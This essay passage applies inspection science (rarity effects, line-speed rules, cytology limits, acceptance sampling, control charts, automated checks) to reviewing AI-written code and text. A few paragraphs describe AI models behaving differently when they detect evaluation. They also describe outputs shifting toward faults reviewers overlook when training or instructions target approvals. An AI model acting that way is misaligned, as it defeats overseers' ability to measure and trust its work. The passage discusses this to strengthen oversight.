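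Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suspected that some of these misses were slips of the finger by people who had got used to pressing "no". When they let participants correct their last answer in a 2007 experiment, most of the extra misses disappeared. But Wolfe's group found that corrections did not remove the effect with harder images resembling X-rays of luggage. The group concluded that rarity mainly shifts the criterion and leaves sensitivity much the same. Wolfe and others later found extra misses among professionals who screen cervical cells, so the problem isn't confined to student volunteers.

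Better production therefore makes the remaining defects harder for people to find. Suppose a workshop reduces its defect rate from 10% to 1%, and its inspector misses defects at the rates Wolfe reported. In a thousand items, escaped defects fall from 16 to 3, but they would have fallen to between 1 and 2 if her detection rate had not changed. She also now catches only 7 defects per thousand items, down from 84.

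If output also rises tenfold, the workshop makes 10,000 items with 100 defects among them, the same number as before. But 30 defects now escape instead of 16, even if the workshop hires enough inspectors to examine every item at the old pace. A software team whose AI agents write much cleaner code, and much more of it, could be in the same position.

Drury considers human detection ineffective where factories achieve one defect in a million. At that rate, someone who examined a thousand items a day would find a defect about once every three years at best. Airports deal with rarity by projecting images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags, which gives screeners something to find and lets managers measure detection.

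### Slaughter lines

US law requires federal inspectors to inspect every bird carcass, so the speed of the line determines how long they have for each one. Under the older Streamlined Inspection System, a chicken line can run at 140 birds a minute with four inspectors. Each inspector handles 35 birds a minute, or one every 1.7 seconds.

In 2014 the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, introduced the optional New Poultry Inspection System. Plant employees now sort, trim and wash the carcasses before a federal inspector at the end of the line sees them. The limit is still 140 birds a minute, but a single inspector looks at them all and has 0.43 seconds for each. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026) proposes raising this limit to 175, which would leave about a third of a second per bird, and raising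 the limit for turkeys from 55 to 60.

FSIS argues that the inspector can work faster because the birds have already been sorted and are more likely to pass. It is reasonable that she needs less time per bird, since she no longer directs the trimming. But the sorting also leaves her searching for rare defects, which Wolfe's results suggest she is more likely to miss.

The main safety evidence is a peer-reviewed study that FSIS commissioned, using data from 97 chicken plants between July 2018 and July 2019. Plants with waivers to exceed 140 birds a minute had no significant increase in *Salmonella* on carcasses or in noncompliance records, the reports that inspectors write when a plant breaks a rule. FSIS gave waivers only to plants with good *Salmonella* results and clean recent records, and several ran at no more than 160. The study is therefore decent evidence that well-run plants can go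 somewhat faster without contaminating more birds, but it provides little evidence about inspection. Inspectors can't see *Salmonella* on a carcass, so the tests don't measure what they catch. The number of noncompliance records depends partly on what inspectors notice, so a hurried inspector who notices less will write fewer.

In a more direct FSIS check, an inspector away from the line examines samples of 10 birds for faecal contamination, signs of blood poisoning and other defects. Comparing those results with the decisions made on the line at several speeds would come much closer to measuring detection.

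Industry groups' arguments are mostly about cost and flexibility. The Meat Institute's *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry* says that regulatory certainty will let packers invest, and that inspectors can slow or stop any line. FSIS's middle estimate of the poultry rule's net benefit is $184 million a year.

Inspectors have objected to the arrangement since its pilot stage in the 1990s. Their union sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held that government inspectors had to inspect carcasses themselves, not just oversee plant employees who did it. More recently, two former line inspectors raised concerns about the 2026 proposal with a lawyer who works with whistleblowers, according to Bloomberg Government's *USDA Line Speed Plan Tests Guardrails of Worker Safety Agency*. Staffing makes the problem worse, as the inspection service has had significant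 losses through buyouts and a hiring freeze, according to Truthout's *Trump’s Biggest Inaugural Donor Won Policy Changes That May Be Harming Workers*.

Much of the public argument concerns injuries to plant workers. A second study for FSIS found that the risk of muscle and joint disorders depended more on how many chicken parts each worker handled per minute than on line speed, and that plants could control that rate by adding staff. The New Lede's *USDA seeks higher slaughterhouse line speeds* reports that 81% of the workers evaluated were at high risk. FSIS cites the study in support of faster lines, but the researchers say the proposal "fundamentally misunderstands and mischaracterizes" their work, according to Grist's *Trump’s plan for ultra-fast meat processing would be a disaster for workers*. The distinction between line speed and individual workload also applies to inspection, because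 a plant can add workers when the line speeds up, but the single inspector at the end has more birds to check.

For pigs, the limit is 1,106 animals an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. FSIS removed it in 2019 for plants in its New Swine Slaughter Inspection System, but a federal court reimposed it in 2021 because the agency had asked for comments on worker safety but had not addressed them. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System* (2026) would again let those plants choose their own speed if they keep the process under control. The Safe Food Coalition's *SFC Comments on Swine Line Speed Rule* (2026) objects that the 2019 rule also replaced *Salmonella* standards for whole carcasses with tests that each plant chooses.

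Both changes were still proposals in the 2026 regulatory agenda, according to Mondaq's *OMB Releases 2026 Unified Agenda Of Regulatory Actions*. In July, NCC Washington Report's *OIRA Releases 2026 Regulatory Plan and Unified Agenda* (2026) described FSIS as working toward a final poultry rule. Until FSIS issues one, the general limit for chickens remains 140, and existing waivers continue. Plants with waivers produced a third of the country's young chickens in 2024.

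### Cervical smears

A cervical smear, or Pap test, spreads many thousands of cells on a glass slide. A technician working a long shift searches each slide under a microscope for the few cells that might be turning cancerous, and most slides have none.

In 1987 Walt Bogdanich of the *Wall Street Journal* exposed laboratories that rushed Pap smears. Some paid technicians by the slide, which rewarded them for looking less carefully. Milwaukee prosecutors later charged a laboratory called Chem-Bio with reckless homicide over the deaths of two women whose smears it had misread.

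Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. Under the federal rules, a technician may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours and must spend at least eight hours on that many, an average of at least 4.8 minutes a slide. The limit is proportionally lower for shorter shifts and applies to a technician's combined work for all employers. It is a maximum rather than a target, and a supervisor must set a personal limit for each technician and reassess it every six months.

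Laboratories must also rescreen at least 10% of the slides that technicians pass as negative, including some from high-risk patients. This recovers few of the abnormal slides that technicians miss. Suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 smears, 200 of them abnormal, and its technicians catch 80% of the abnormal ones and miss 40. A random tenth of the slides passed as negative will contain about 4 of those 40, and an equally accurate second technician will find about 3. Overall detection rises from 80% to less than 82%. Rescreening is more useful for estimating how many abnormal slides technicians miss.

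A quick second look at every negative slide can do better for the same effort. By the search formula above, a second person who spends a tenth of the normal time on each slide would find about 15% of the missed abnormal slides, or 6 of the 40. This calculation assumes that the second person's misses are independent of the first person's, which is optimistic when some abnormal cells are hard for anyone to recognise. British laboratories adopted this kind of rapid rescreening.

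The legal limit became less protective when computers began to pick out the parts of a slide most worth examining. A slide counts as half if the technician views only those parts, so the daily maximum could reach 200. After studies linked heavier workloads to fewer detected abnormalities, the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that laboratories using such systems average fewer than 70 slides a day per technician.

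### Reading code and AI-written text

No law limits how many lines of code a person may review in a day, and people recommend specific limits more confidently than the evidence justifies. Much of their advice comes from a study at Cisco, published in 2006 by SmartBear, a company that sells code review software. It covered 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code. When reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. SmartBear recommended reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time.

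Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, though. Reviewers may have read some changes quickly because they were simple, and simple changes have fewer defects to find. Large changes can also include long stretches of routine code, which would lower the number of defects found per line even if the reviewer missed nothing.

Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk's 2009 study used better data, from a training course in which engineers wrote small programs, reviewed their own work and logged the defects that appeared later. At 200 lines an hour or slower, code reviews caught more than half of the defects. The result may not carry over to reviews of other people's changes to a large system, but the rate is not far from Fagan's 125 to 150 lines an hour.

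A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would have needed about 10 minutes for the median pull request before the surge at the company He and colleagues studied, and 18 minutes after it. Because each developer also submitted more than twice as many pull requests, the time needed to read one developer's monthly output at that rate rose from under 4 hours to more than 13. This estimate is rough because it treats every pull request as median-sized, but it may help explain why reviewers there approved so many without comment.

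AI-written text is also hard to review because people often treat fluency as a sign of competence. In experiments published in 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues had people read a language model's answers and explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate, and didn't help them recognise errors. But the participants were judging answers to test questions, often outside their own knowledge, whereas a professional reviewer can run the code or look up the source.

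In an experiment closer to professional practice, presented in 2025, Rosalia Tufano and colleagues asked 29 experienced developers to review programs with known problems, some with an AI-generated review to start from and some without. Those with the AI review found a larger number of minor problems, but not of serious ones, and they concentrated on the places it had pointed out. This is an early sign of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid and miss what it does not flag.

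No one seems to have run an experiment like See's on AI-written code, with professional reviewers, planted defects, and a count of both misses and false alarms. It would need to vary the reading speed and the share of changes that contain a defect. The rarity effect may be weaker in code, because a reviewer follows the code's logic rather than only looking for a known kind of object. It could also be stronger, because a serious fault can involve several lines that each look fine alone.

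## Checking samples and controlling the process

The workshop's inspector can carefully check 1,000 of the day's 5,000 items and use the results to decide about the rest. Factories have worked this way for about a century. Dodge and Romig (1929), of Bell Telephone Laboratories, used probability theory in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* to work out how a buyer could keep out bad batches with as little inspection as possible.

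Sometimes checking a sample is the only option. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of wartime bullets. Test-firing every bullet would leave none to use, but without any testing the army may discover in battle that they don't work.

### Judging a batch by 50 items

A sampling plan sets how many items of a batch to inspect and how many defects lead to its rejection. In the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the normal plan for batches of 151 to 280 items with an agreed quality limit of 1% defective is to inspect 50 items at random and accept the batch if at most 1 is defective. The workshop could divide its daily output into 20 batches of 250, and the samples would use up the inspector's 1,000 inspections.

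If each item has a chance p of being defective, the inspector accepts the batch when she finds no defects or exactly one:

Chance of acceptance = (1 − p)⁵⁰ + 50 × p × (1 − p)⁴⁹

At a 1% defect rate the two terms are 60.5% and 30.6%, so she accepts 91% of batches. The other 9% is the producer's risk, the chance that she rejects a batch from a process that meets the agreed limit. At an 8% defect rate she still accepts 8% of batches. This is the consumer's risk, the chance that she accepts a batch the buyer considers clearly bad. Designers customarily aim for a producer's risk of about 5% and a consumer's risk of about 10%.

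What reaches customers also depends on what happens to rejected batches. If someone inspects them in full and replaces every defective item, the average share of defective items that leave the workshop is:

Average outgoing quality = chance of acceptance × defect rate × share of the batch left uninspected

| Defect rate | Batches accepted | Average outgoing quality | Average inspections per batch of 250 |
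|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% | 0.4% defective | 55 |
| 1% | 91% | 0.7% | 68 |
| 2% | 74% | 1.2% | 103 |
| 3% | 56% | 1.3% | 139 |
| 4% | 40% | 1.3% | 170 |
| 8% | 8% | 0.5% | 233 |

The outgoing defect rate never gets much above 1.3%, however bad production becomes, because worse batches trigger more full inspections. But at a 2% defect rate in production, the 20 batches need about 2,060 inspections a day, twice what the inspector can manage. If rejected batches pile up and a manager releases them unchecked, the limit no longer holds.

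Sampling helps most when defect rates differ between batches. If every item has the same independent 2% chance of being defective, the inspector learns nothing from a sample about the other 200 items in the batch. Rejecting the batch helps only because someone then inspects those items, and about 59 defects a day still reach customers. Suppose instead that 16 of the 20 batches are perfect and the other 4 have a 10% defect rate, perhaps because of a worn tool. The workshop still makes 100 defective items a day, but the inspector now rejects each bad batch 97% of the time. About 3 defects a day reach customers, and she and her helpers do fewer inspections.

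The size of a sample matters much more than the share of the batch it makes up. A sample of 50 is about as informative for a batch of 25,000 as for a batch of 250. Sampling can therefore keep up with rising output if batches get bigger, but each wrong decision then affects more items, and a bigger batch is less likely to be uniform.

Distinguishing between batches with closer defect rates takes larger samples. For batches of 500, *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a plan with a sample of 51 that accepts about 95% of batches at 5% defective and 20% at 15% defective. If the 20% acceptance rate must instead apply at 8% defective, the sample rises to 226, nearly half the batch. Taking a second sample only when the first gives a doubtful result can save some of this work.

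These calculations also assume that the inspector makes no mistakes. If she catches 80% of defects, as in the earlier example, she will accept 16% of batches at an 8% defect rate, twice the figure in the table. False alarms have a larger effect. If she also flags 5% of sound items and nobody rechecks them, she will accept only about 21% of batches at a 1% defect rate.

The military tables add rules for a supplier whose batches keep failing. Under the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the last edition of MIL-STD-105, inspection becomes stricter when two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail. For the workshop's plan, the stricter rule is a sample of 80 items, still with at most 1 defect allowed, which lowers the chance of accepting a batch with 4% defects from 40% to 17%. After five more rejections, sampling stops until the supplier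 has dealt with the cause. A supplier whose batches keep being returned has a much stronger reason to care what inspectors find than production managers at Hawthorne had.

### Sampling a stream

Many products come off a line one at a time and never form a natural batch. Dodge published a plan for this case in 1943. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes the procedure:

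1. Inspect every item until a set number in a row, i, are sound.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the items.
3. On finding a defective item, return to step 1.

The inspector rejects every defective item she finds and accepts everything else, including the items she never looked at. Over the long run, if each item has the same chance p of being defective, the share she inspects is:

Share inspected = f ÷ (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)ⁱ)

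With i = 50 and f = 1/10, the inspector checks 16% of items at a 1% defect rate, 23% at 2%, 59% at 5% and 96% at 10%. Inspection increases as quality falls, and on average no more than about 2.2% of outgoing items are defective.

That limit holds when production is in statistical control. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, defines this as every item having the same chance of being defective, independently of the others. Lieberman's *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (1953) proved that without this assumption, Dodge's procedure still guarantees a limit, but a different one.

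The new limit can be much worse. A line might make only sound items while the inspector checks everything, and only defective ones once she starts sampling. Each cycle begins with 50 sound items. She then checks one item in ten at random, so on average 9 defective items get past her before she catches the tenth. That makes 9 escaped defects in every 60 items, or 15%. A producer who knows when the inspector is checking everything could do this, though no ordinary machine behaves this way.

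### Control charts

A sampling plan is a way to decide what to do with finished items. Walter Shewhart, also of Bell Laboratories, wanted to know when the process that made them had changed. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* explains that he separated the ordinary variation always present in a process, which has common causes, from variation caused by an unusual disturbance, called an assignable cause. A manager who reacts to ordinary variation, for instance by adjusting a machine after every slightly bad day, may make the results worse.

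Suppose the inspector takes 200 items a day at random and plots the share that are defective. The average over several weeks is 2%. Shewhart's upper limit is three standard deviations above that average:

Upper limit = 0.02 + 3 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 200) = 0.0497, or 4.97%

In a sample of 200, this comes to 9.9 items, so she does nothing unusual on a day with 9 defects but looks for a cause on a day with 10.

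For a measurement that follows a bell curve, Maghsoodloo gives 27 false alarms in 10,000 samples, counting both the upper and lower limits. Counts of rare defects don't follow a bell curve closely. A process with a steady 2% defect rate would produce 10 or more defects in about 75 of 10,000 samples, which is about one false alarm every six months if the inspector samples each working day. The chart is also fairly slow to reveal a change. If the defect rate doubles to 4%, each sample has only a 28% chance of crossing the limit, so the inspector will typically need three or four days to notice.

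*Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* describes a factory that made cardboard cans for frozen orange juice. Inspectors checked 50 cans every half hour, and 2 of the first 30 samples crossed the control limit. An inexperienced temporary operator had been running the machine during one of those half hours, and the machine had started on a new batch of cardboard during the other. With those samples removed, the process looked close to stable, even though 21.5% of the cans were defective. The factory's engineers adjusted the machine, which cut the rate to 11%, but they could not tell from the chart what to fix next.

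### Preventing defects at the source

The statistician W. Edwards Deming thought that factories relied far too much on final inspection. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points* lists "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality" as the third of his principles for managers. A factory that relies on inspection pays to make a defective item, find it, and then repair or scrap it, while the cause of the defect remains and produces more defective items. Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection* reports that Deming compared this to burning the toast and then scraping it.

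The American military, which had done more than anyone to spread sampling, came to much the same view. The Department of Defense's *Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (MIL-STD-1916, 1996) acknowledges that sampling on its own "does not control or improve quality". It encourages suppliers to replace the prescribed sampling with evidence that their processes are under control.

One way to prevent defects is mistake-proofing, which the Japanese engineer Shigeo Shingo developed in the 1960s under the name *poka-yoke*. In his best-known example, workers assembling a switch sometimes forgot to put in one of its two springs. Shingo had them lay two springs in a dish before assembling each switch. If a spring was still in the dish when the switch was finished, the worker knew they had left it out.

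Toyota also let workers stop the production line when they saw a problem. Although one fault can idle everyone, people look for the cause while the evidence is still in front of them, and the line doesn't make hundreds more items with the same fault before an inspector at the end finds the first.

Deming argued against depending on inspection, but he did not reject all inspection. Baudin (2012) notes in *Deming's Point 3 of 14* that final testing never completely disappeared even in the car industry, where makers still test every engine. Deming also had a cost-based rule for when to inspect all items or none.

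His argument applies reasonably well to AI-written work. Pull requests differ, but their faults often share a cause, such as an instruction that leaves out how the company handles customer data. Correcting that instruction once can improve thousands of later changes, while a reviewer who corrects each change separately has to keep fixing the same fault. This approach is limited because most teams rent their model from another company and can only change what goes into it.

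### What counts as a defect in AI output

Sampling and control charts both require a clear way to tell whether an item is defective. A gauge can settle this for a bolt, but competent people disagree about code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have merged only about two thirds of the human-written changes. Even after allowing for this inconsistency, METR found that about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automated tests were not good enough to merge. The AI systems had no chance to revise their work after comments, as a human author would, so this is a harsh measure of what they can do but a fairer one of the quality of unreviewed changes.

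Reviewers probably agree more when the question is narrower. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), doctors compared AI-written medical notes with transcripts of the consultations and counted a sentence as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it. Of 12,999 sentences, 1.47% were hallucinations, and the doctors judged that 44% of those could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

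The sentences came from 450 notes, so there were about 42 unsupported sentences per hundred notes. A clinic that tolerated 2% defective would be satisfied with the rate per sentence but probably alarmed by the rate per note. Under MIL-STD-105, inspectors can count either defective items or defects per hundred items, and critical, major and minor defects can have separate limits. An organisation that samples AI output has to make the same choices before it starts, or it may choose whichever definition gives the better number.

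### Whether the output comes from one process

Under the military tables, each batch should contain items of a single type, made under essentially the same conditions at about the same time. AI output often doesn't meet this standard, because even if a company uses one model for everything, the model's error rate depends on what people ask it to do.

Suppose 90% of requests are routine and 0.5% of the answers to them are defective, while the other 10% are unusual and 15.5% of those answers are defective. The overall defect rate is 2%. If the share of unusual requests rises to 30%, the overall rate becomes 5%, and a control chart will signal a change even though the model is the same. A growing share of routine requests can also hide a decline in the model's performance on unusual ones. The usual remedy is to divide the output by type of task and sample each type separately. This takes more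 reviewing, because each type needs a sample large enough to be useful.

A random sample of last month's output gives a valid estimate of last month's defect rate even if the model changed three times during the month. But the company can't safely assume that next month's rate will be the same.

Model updates make that assumption especially weak. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916* allows continuous sampling only while all items have the same configuration and come from stable conditions. If either condition fails, or production halts for more than three operating days, the inspector goes back to checking every item. A software team could apply the same rule whenever it changes its model, its standing instructions or the tools its agents can use. It would need a long run of sound items before returning to sampling, since 50 in a row would show only that the defect rate is probably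 below about 6%. A team that makes such a change every fortnight might spend much of its time on full inspection. Weekly control charts would not solve this problem, because a doubling of the defect rate could easily go unnoticed until the next update.

### Which items the reviewer sees

In random sampling, every item has a known chance of selection, whatever anyone thinks of its quality. Ordinary review rarely works this way. At the company studied by He and colleagues, a third of pull requests went without human review. These were not chosen at random, so the quality of the reviewed changes is a poor guide to the quality of the others. The company could learn a lot by having experienced engineers slowly review a random sample of a few hundred unreviewed changes.

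*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is one of the largest published audits of AI output. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious problems with sources in 31%. With so many answers, chance alone would shift the 45% by only about two percentage points, but the choice of questions matters more. The broadcasters wrote the questions themselves, so the figure describes how the assistants handled that set in mid-2025. The share of bad answers among everything that users ask could be higher or lower. The broadcasters also have a stake in how AI companies treat their journalism, though the journalists judged answers against written criteria.

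A further problem with prepared test questions is that a model, unlike a bolt, may behave differently when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could often distinguish test conversations from real use, though less reliably than people could. A model that behaves better in tests would resemble the imaginary production line that makes sound items only during full inspection. Sampling real work after the model has finished it largely removes this problem, because the model can't tell from the task whether a reviewer will look at the result.

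Checking samples doesn't prevent a gradual shift toward defects that reviewers overlook. If a developer trains a model on reviewers' approvals, or a team rewrites its instructions until the sampled items pass, mainly the faults that reviewers notice will become rarer. The measured defect rate then falls faster than the real one. A different reviewer examining some of the accepted items in much greater depth would help reveal the gap.

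### Rare, severe errors

Suppose a reviewer checks 300 random items and finds no defects. If the true defect rate were 1%, she would find none only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, when a sample has no defects, the 95% upper bound on the defect rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of items checked.

For an error that deletes customer records or gives a patient the wrong dose, a rate of 1% is far too high. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a reviewer would have to check about 30,000 items and find no defects. A typical pull request at the company in He's study would take 18 minutes to read. At that speed, 30,000 items would take 9,000 hours, or more than four years of one person's work, and the model would be obsolete long before she finished. This also assumes that she catches every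 defect. If she catches only half, finding none in 300 items shows only that the rate is below about 2%.

According to the Department of Defense, the military tables also do not suit products where manufacturers can achieve defect rates of a few parts per million. For characteristics where a defect would be dangerous, MIL-STD-1916 requires automated screening of every item or a manufacturing step that fails safely, and uses sampling to check that the safeguard works. If a dangerous defect turns up, the supplier must stop deliveries, find the cause and screen all available items.

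The equivalent for an AI agent is to block the most harmful actions, for example by denying it permission to delete the customer database. Reviewers can then test that restriction with a few hundred deliberate attempts to get around it, which is a much better use of their time than reading 30,000 ordinary changes in which the agent probably never touched the database.

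## Automated checks and AI reviewers

Sampling leaves most items unchecked, whereas a machine can examine every item at the speed of the production line. But it is hard to know how many defects the machine misses, and having people recheck the items can't settle this because people miss defects too. Makers of injectable medicines have long dealt with this problem because regulators expect them to inspect every container they fill.

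### How a machine qualifies to replace an inspector

An inspection machine checks filled vials for particles such as glass splinters and fibres. It spins each vial and stops it abruptly, so the liquid keeps turning while a camera takes several pictures. Anything that moves between pictures is probably a particle, and a mark that stays still is probably a scratch on the glass.

Human inspectors often disagree about such vials, and the same inspector may reject one in the morning and pass it in the afternoon. In 1980 Julius Knapp and H. K. Kushner published a method that makes use of this inconsistency, now known as the Knapp test:

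1. The manufacturer assembles a few hundred containers, some sound and some with defects of various kinds and sizes.
2. Several inspectors examine the whole set many times, in controlled light and at a fixed pace. Five inspectors who each go through it ten times produce 50 decisions on every container.
3. Containers that people reject at least 70% of the time form the "reject zone".
4. The machine inspects the same set repeatedly. To qualify, it must reject the containers in the reject zone at least as often, on average, as people did. The manufacturer also counts how many sound containers it rejects.

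Suppose the reject zone holds 30 vials with dark fibres and 10 with clear glass splinters, and people reject these 40 vials 86% of the time on average. A machine that rejects every fibre and 60% of the splinters scores 90% and qualifies, although it may be much worse than people at finding glass. A careful manufacturer scores each kind of defect separately. The test also doesn't cover defects that people usually miss. If inspectors reject a vial with a very fine particle only 20% of the time, that vial falls outside the reject zone, and a machine could accept it every time and still qualify.

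The same test would be hard to run on an AI code reviewer because engineers remember bugs they have already found. The test would need many engineers to each read the same changes once, and few companies would pay for that.

A method that takes less work is to plant known defects, called seeded defects, and count how many the check finds. Suppose a team plants 50 bugs in a program, and a check finds 40 of them along with 120 genuine bugs. The check appears to catch 80% of bugs, so the program probably had about 150 genuine ones, of which 30 remain. But if the planted bugs were easier to find, and the check catches only half of the genuine ones, 120 remain, four times the estimate.

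*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open AI models, notes that tests of AI's ability to find errors in mathematics papers can use inserted errors that are stranger than any that arise in practice. Errors that led to published corrections and retractions are more natural, but they may be easier to find than average because someone eventually found all of them.

### Most of the alarms are false

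Suppose an automated check with a detection rate of 90% examines 10,000 items, of which 1% are defective, and raises false alarms on 5% of the sound ones. It catches 90 of the 100 defective items and misses 10. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound items, which brings the total flagged to 585. Researchers who test AI systems call the detection rate "recall" and the share of flagged items that are defective "precision". Here recall is 90%, but precision is only 90 ÷ 585, or about 15%.

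The check can still save a lot of work. At five minutes per item, a person needs 49 hours to review the flagged items, compared with 833 hours to examine everything. However, she spends most of the 49 hours on sound items, and after enough false alarms she may start to dismiss flags too quickly. If she wrongly dismisses a fifth of the real catches, another 18 defects escape, nearly twice as many as the machine missed.

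As production improves and defects become rarer, a larger share of an automated check's flags are false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 items are defective, a defect rate of 0.1%. A check that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the good items raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2 in 100 flags are real. Making the check flag fewer items would let more defects through, as it does with a human inspector.

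A second check that looks only at flagged items is often a better remedy. If, in the original example, it removes 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the defects that were flagged, the person receives about 135 items, 86 of them defective. The two checks together miss 14 or 15 defects.

### The layers of checking in software

A software team usually puts each change through several automated checks, which look for different things.

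| Check | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run | Broken grammar and, in many languages, the wrong type of data, such as text in place of a number | Valid code that does the wrong thing |
| Tests, which run the code on chosen inputs | Wrong results on those inputs | Wrong results on inputs that nobody tried |
| Static analysis, which examines code without running it | Known patterns of fault, such as a database query that an attacker could alter | Faults that depend on what the code is for |
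| AI reviewer | Ordinary bugs, and code that doesn't match its description | Requirements that nobody wrote down, and mistakes it shares with the author |
| Staged release, which gives a new version to a few users first | Faults that quickly cause crashes or complaints | Rare faults and slow damage |

Suppose a shop wants free delivery for orders over £50, and an AI agent misreads this and gives free delivery to orders under £50. The code compiles and passes static analysis. A test with a £60 order will catch the mistake if the person who wrote it understood the rule. But if the agent also wrote the tests, it probably built the same misreading into them, and they will pass. An AI reviewer could catch the mistake if it sees the shop's original request, but it has little chance if it sees only the code and the agent's description.

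Staged release is valuable because it checks the code against real use, but it can miss a fault if too few people use the new version. If a fault affects one user in 10,000 and the first 1,000 users get the new version, there is a 90% chance that none of them encounters it.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update made CrowdStrike's software read a 21st input when the program supplied only 20. An automated validator had passed the file because it was written on the same mistaken assumption that there would be 21. Earlier tests had missed the fault because they did not use the 21st input. CrowdStrike then sent the file to customers without a staged release, which was the check most likely to reveal the problem.

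### How well AI reviewers do

AI reviewers are now common. At the company He and colleagues studied, they reviewed 84% of pull requests. But there is little good evidence of how much they catch. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested eight leading models on 350 pull requests and found that they detected 15% to 31% of the problems human reviewers had raised. Stronger models have come out since, so this range is probably out of date. Human comments are also a poor standard for recall, because they leave out bugs that people missed and include matters of taste that a good automated check might reasonably ignore.

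Vendors report much higher numbers. Greptile, which sells an AI reviewer, announced in 2025 that it caught 82% of the bugs in a set of 50 pull requests from five open-source projects. Its competitor Augment Code tested several tools on pull requests from the same collection, using a longer list of known problems, and measured Greptile's recall at about 45%. Augment's tool came first, with about 55% recall and 65% precision. Both tests may have been honest, but each company ranked first in a test where it chose what to count as a bug.

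Another approach is to measure how often developers act on the comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong et al., 2026) examined more than 278,000 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted roughly one in six code suggestions from AI agents, compared with more than half of those from people. Some of the unused AI suggestions pointed to real problems that the developers fixed in another way, so the adoption rate understates how useful the comments were. It also doesn't account for bugs the reviewer missed.

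AI reviewers can be much more precise when the standard is clear. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts checked all 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26 of them, a precision of about 90%. The judge raised the false alarms because it treated a difference from a longer human proof as a missing case, although the AI had proved exactly what the statement asked for. Its flags were therefore worth reading, but a judge can reach high precision by flagging only obvious errors, and checking the flagged errors doesn't measure how many it missed.

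Companies tend to check what their AI reviewers flag more than what they miss. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. In the survey, 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. Only 22% said their organisations track escaped defects, and 24% said they track no review metrics. Most of these organisations will soon learn if their AI reviewer raises too many false alarms, but few collect the data that would show how much it misses. The AI review vendor CodeRabbit sponsored the survey, so it may have attracted people who were already worried about review.

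### Filtering work for a few experts

When sound items are rare, false alarms can do more harm than missed defects. A laboratory might ask an AI model for 1,000 proofs of difficult conjectures and receive 20 valid ones. Experts can't read all 1,000, but an automated filter that rejects the valid proofs would discard what the laboratory was looking for.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore limit the share of valid proofs that a filter may reject, and then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible. They found that asking an AI model for its verdict many times, and rejecting a proof when enough of the votes go against it, helps only up to a point, because additional votes mostly repeat the same judgment.

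Their own system, OSVerify, splits the job into finding possible errors and judging them:

1. A model divides the proof into two parts and each part into two again, unless a part is already simple enough.
2. For the whole proof and each part, the model lists anything that might be an error. It sees the complete proof every time, so it doesn't lose the context.
3. Another step takes one suspected error at a time and asks whether it is real, and whether it would invalidate the proof. The system repeats this judgment 16 times for each suspected error.
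4. The system rejects the proof if enough of those judgments agree on any single serious error.

This works because it is easier to judge a specific suspected error than to decide whether a long argument is sound. Nie and colleagues tested the same model on both tasks using research-level problems. They measured how well it separated bad cases from good ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on suspected errors.

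The table applies their results for research-level proofs to the imaginary laboratory. Each method may reject at most 5% of valid proofs, so 19 of the 20 valid proofs reach the experts.

| Method | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs left for experts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated voting | 35.9% | 628 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 412 |
| OSVerify with extra training for judging errors | 62.3% | 369 |

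In tests by Nie and colleagues, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid proofs that people would have to read by an average of 46% compared with voting, and by 57% after training. Even with the best method, experts in the example would still read about 20 invalid proofs for each valid one. Nie and colleagues also chose each method's cutoff using the proofs they tested it on, which a laboratory with new problems couldn't do. They used fairly weak models to imitate problems too hard for a model, so the percentages may not hold for stronger models.

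### Checks that miss the same defects

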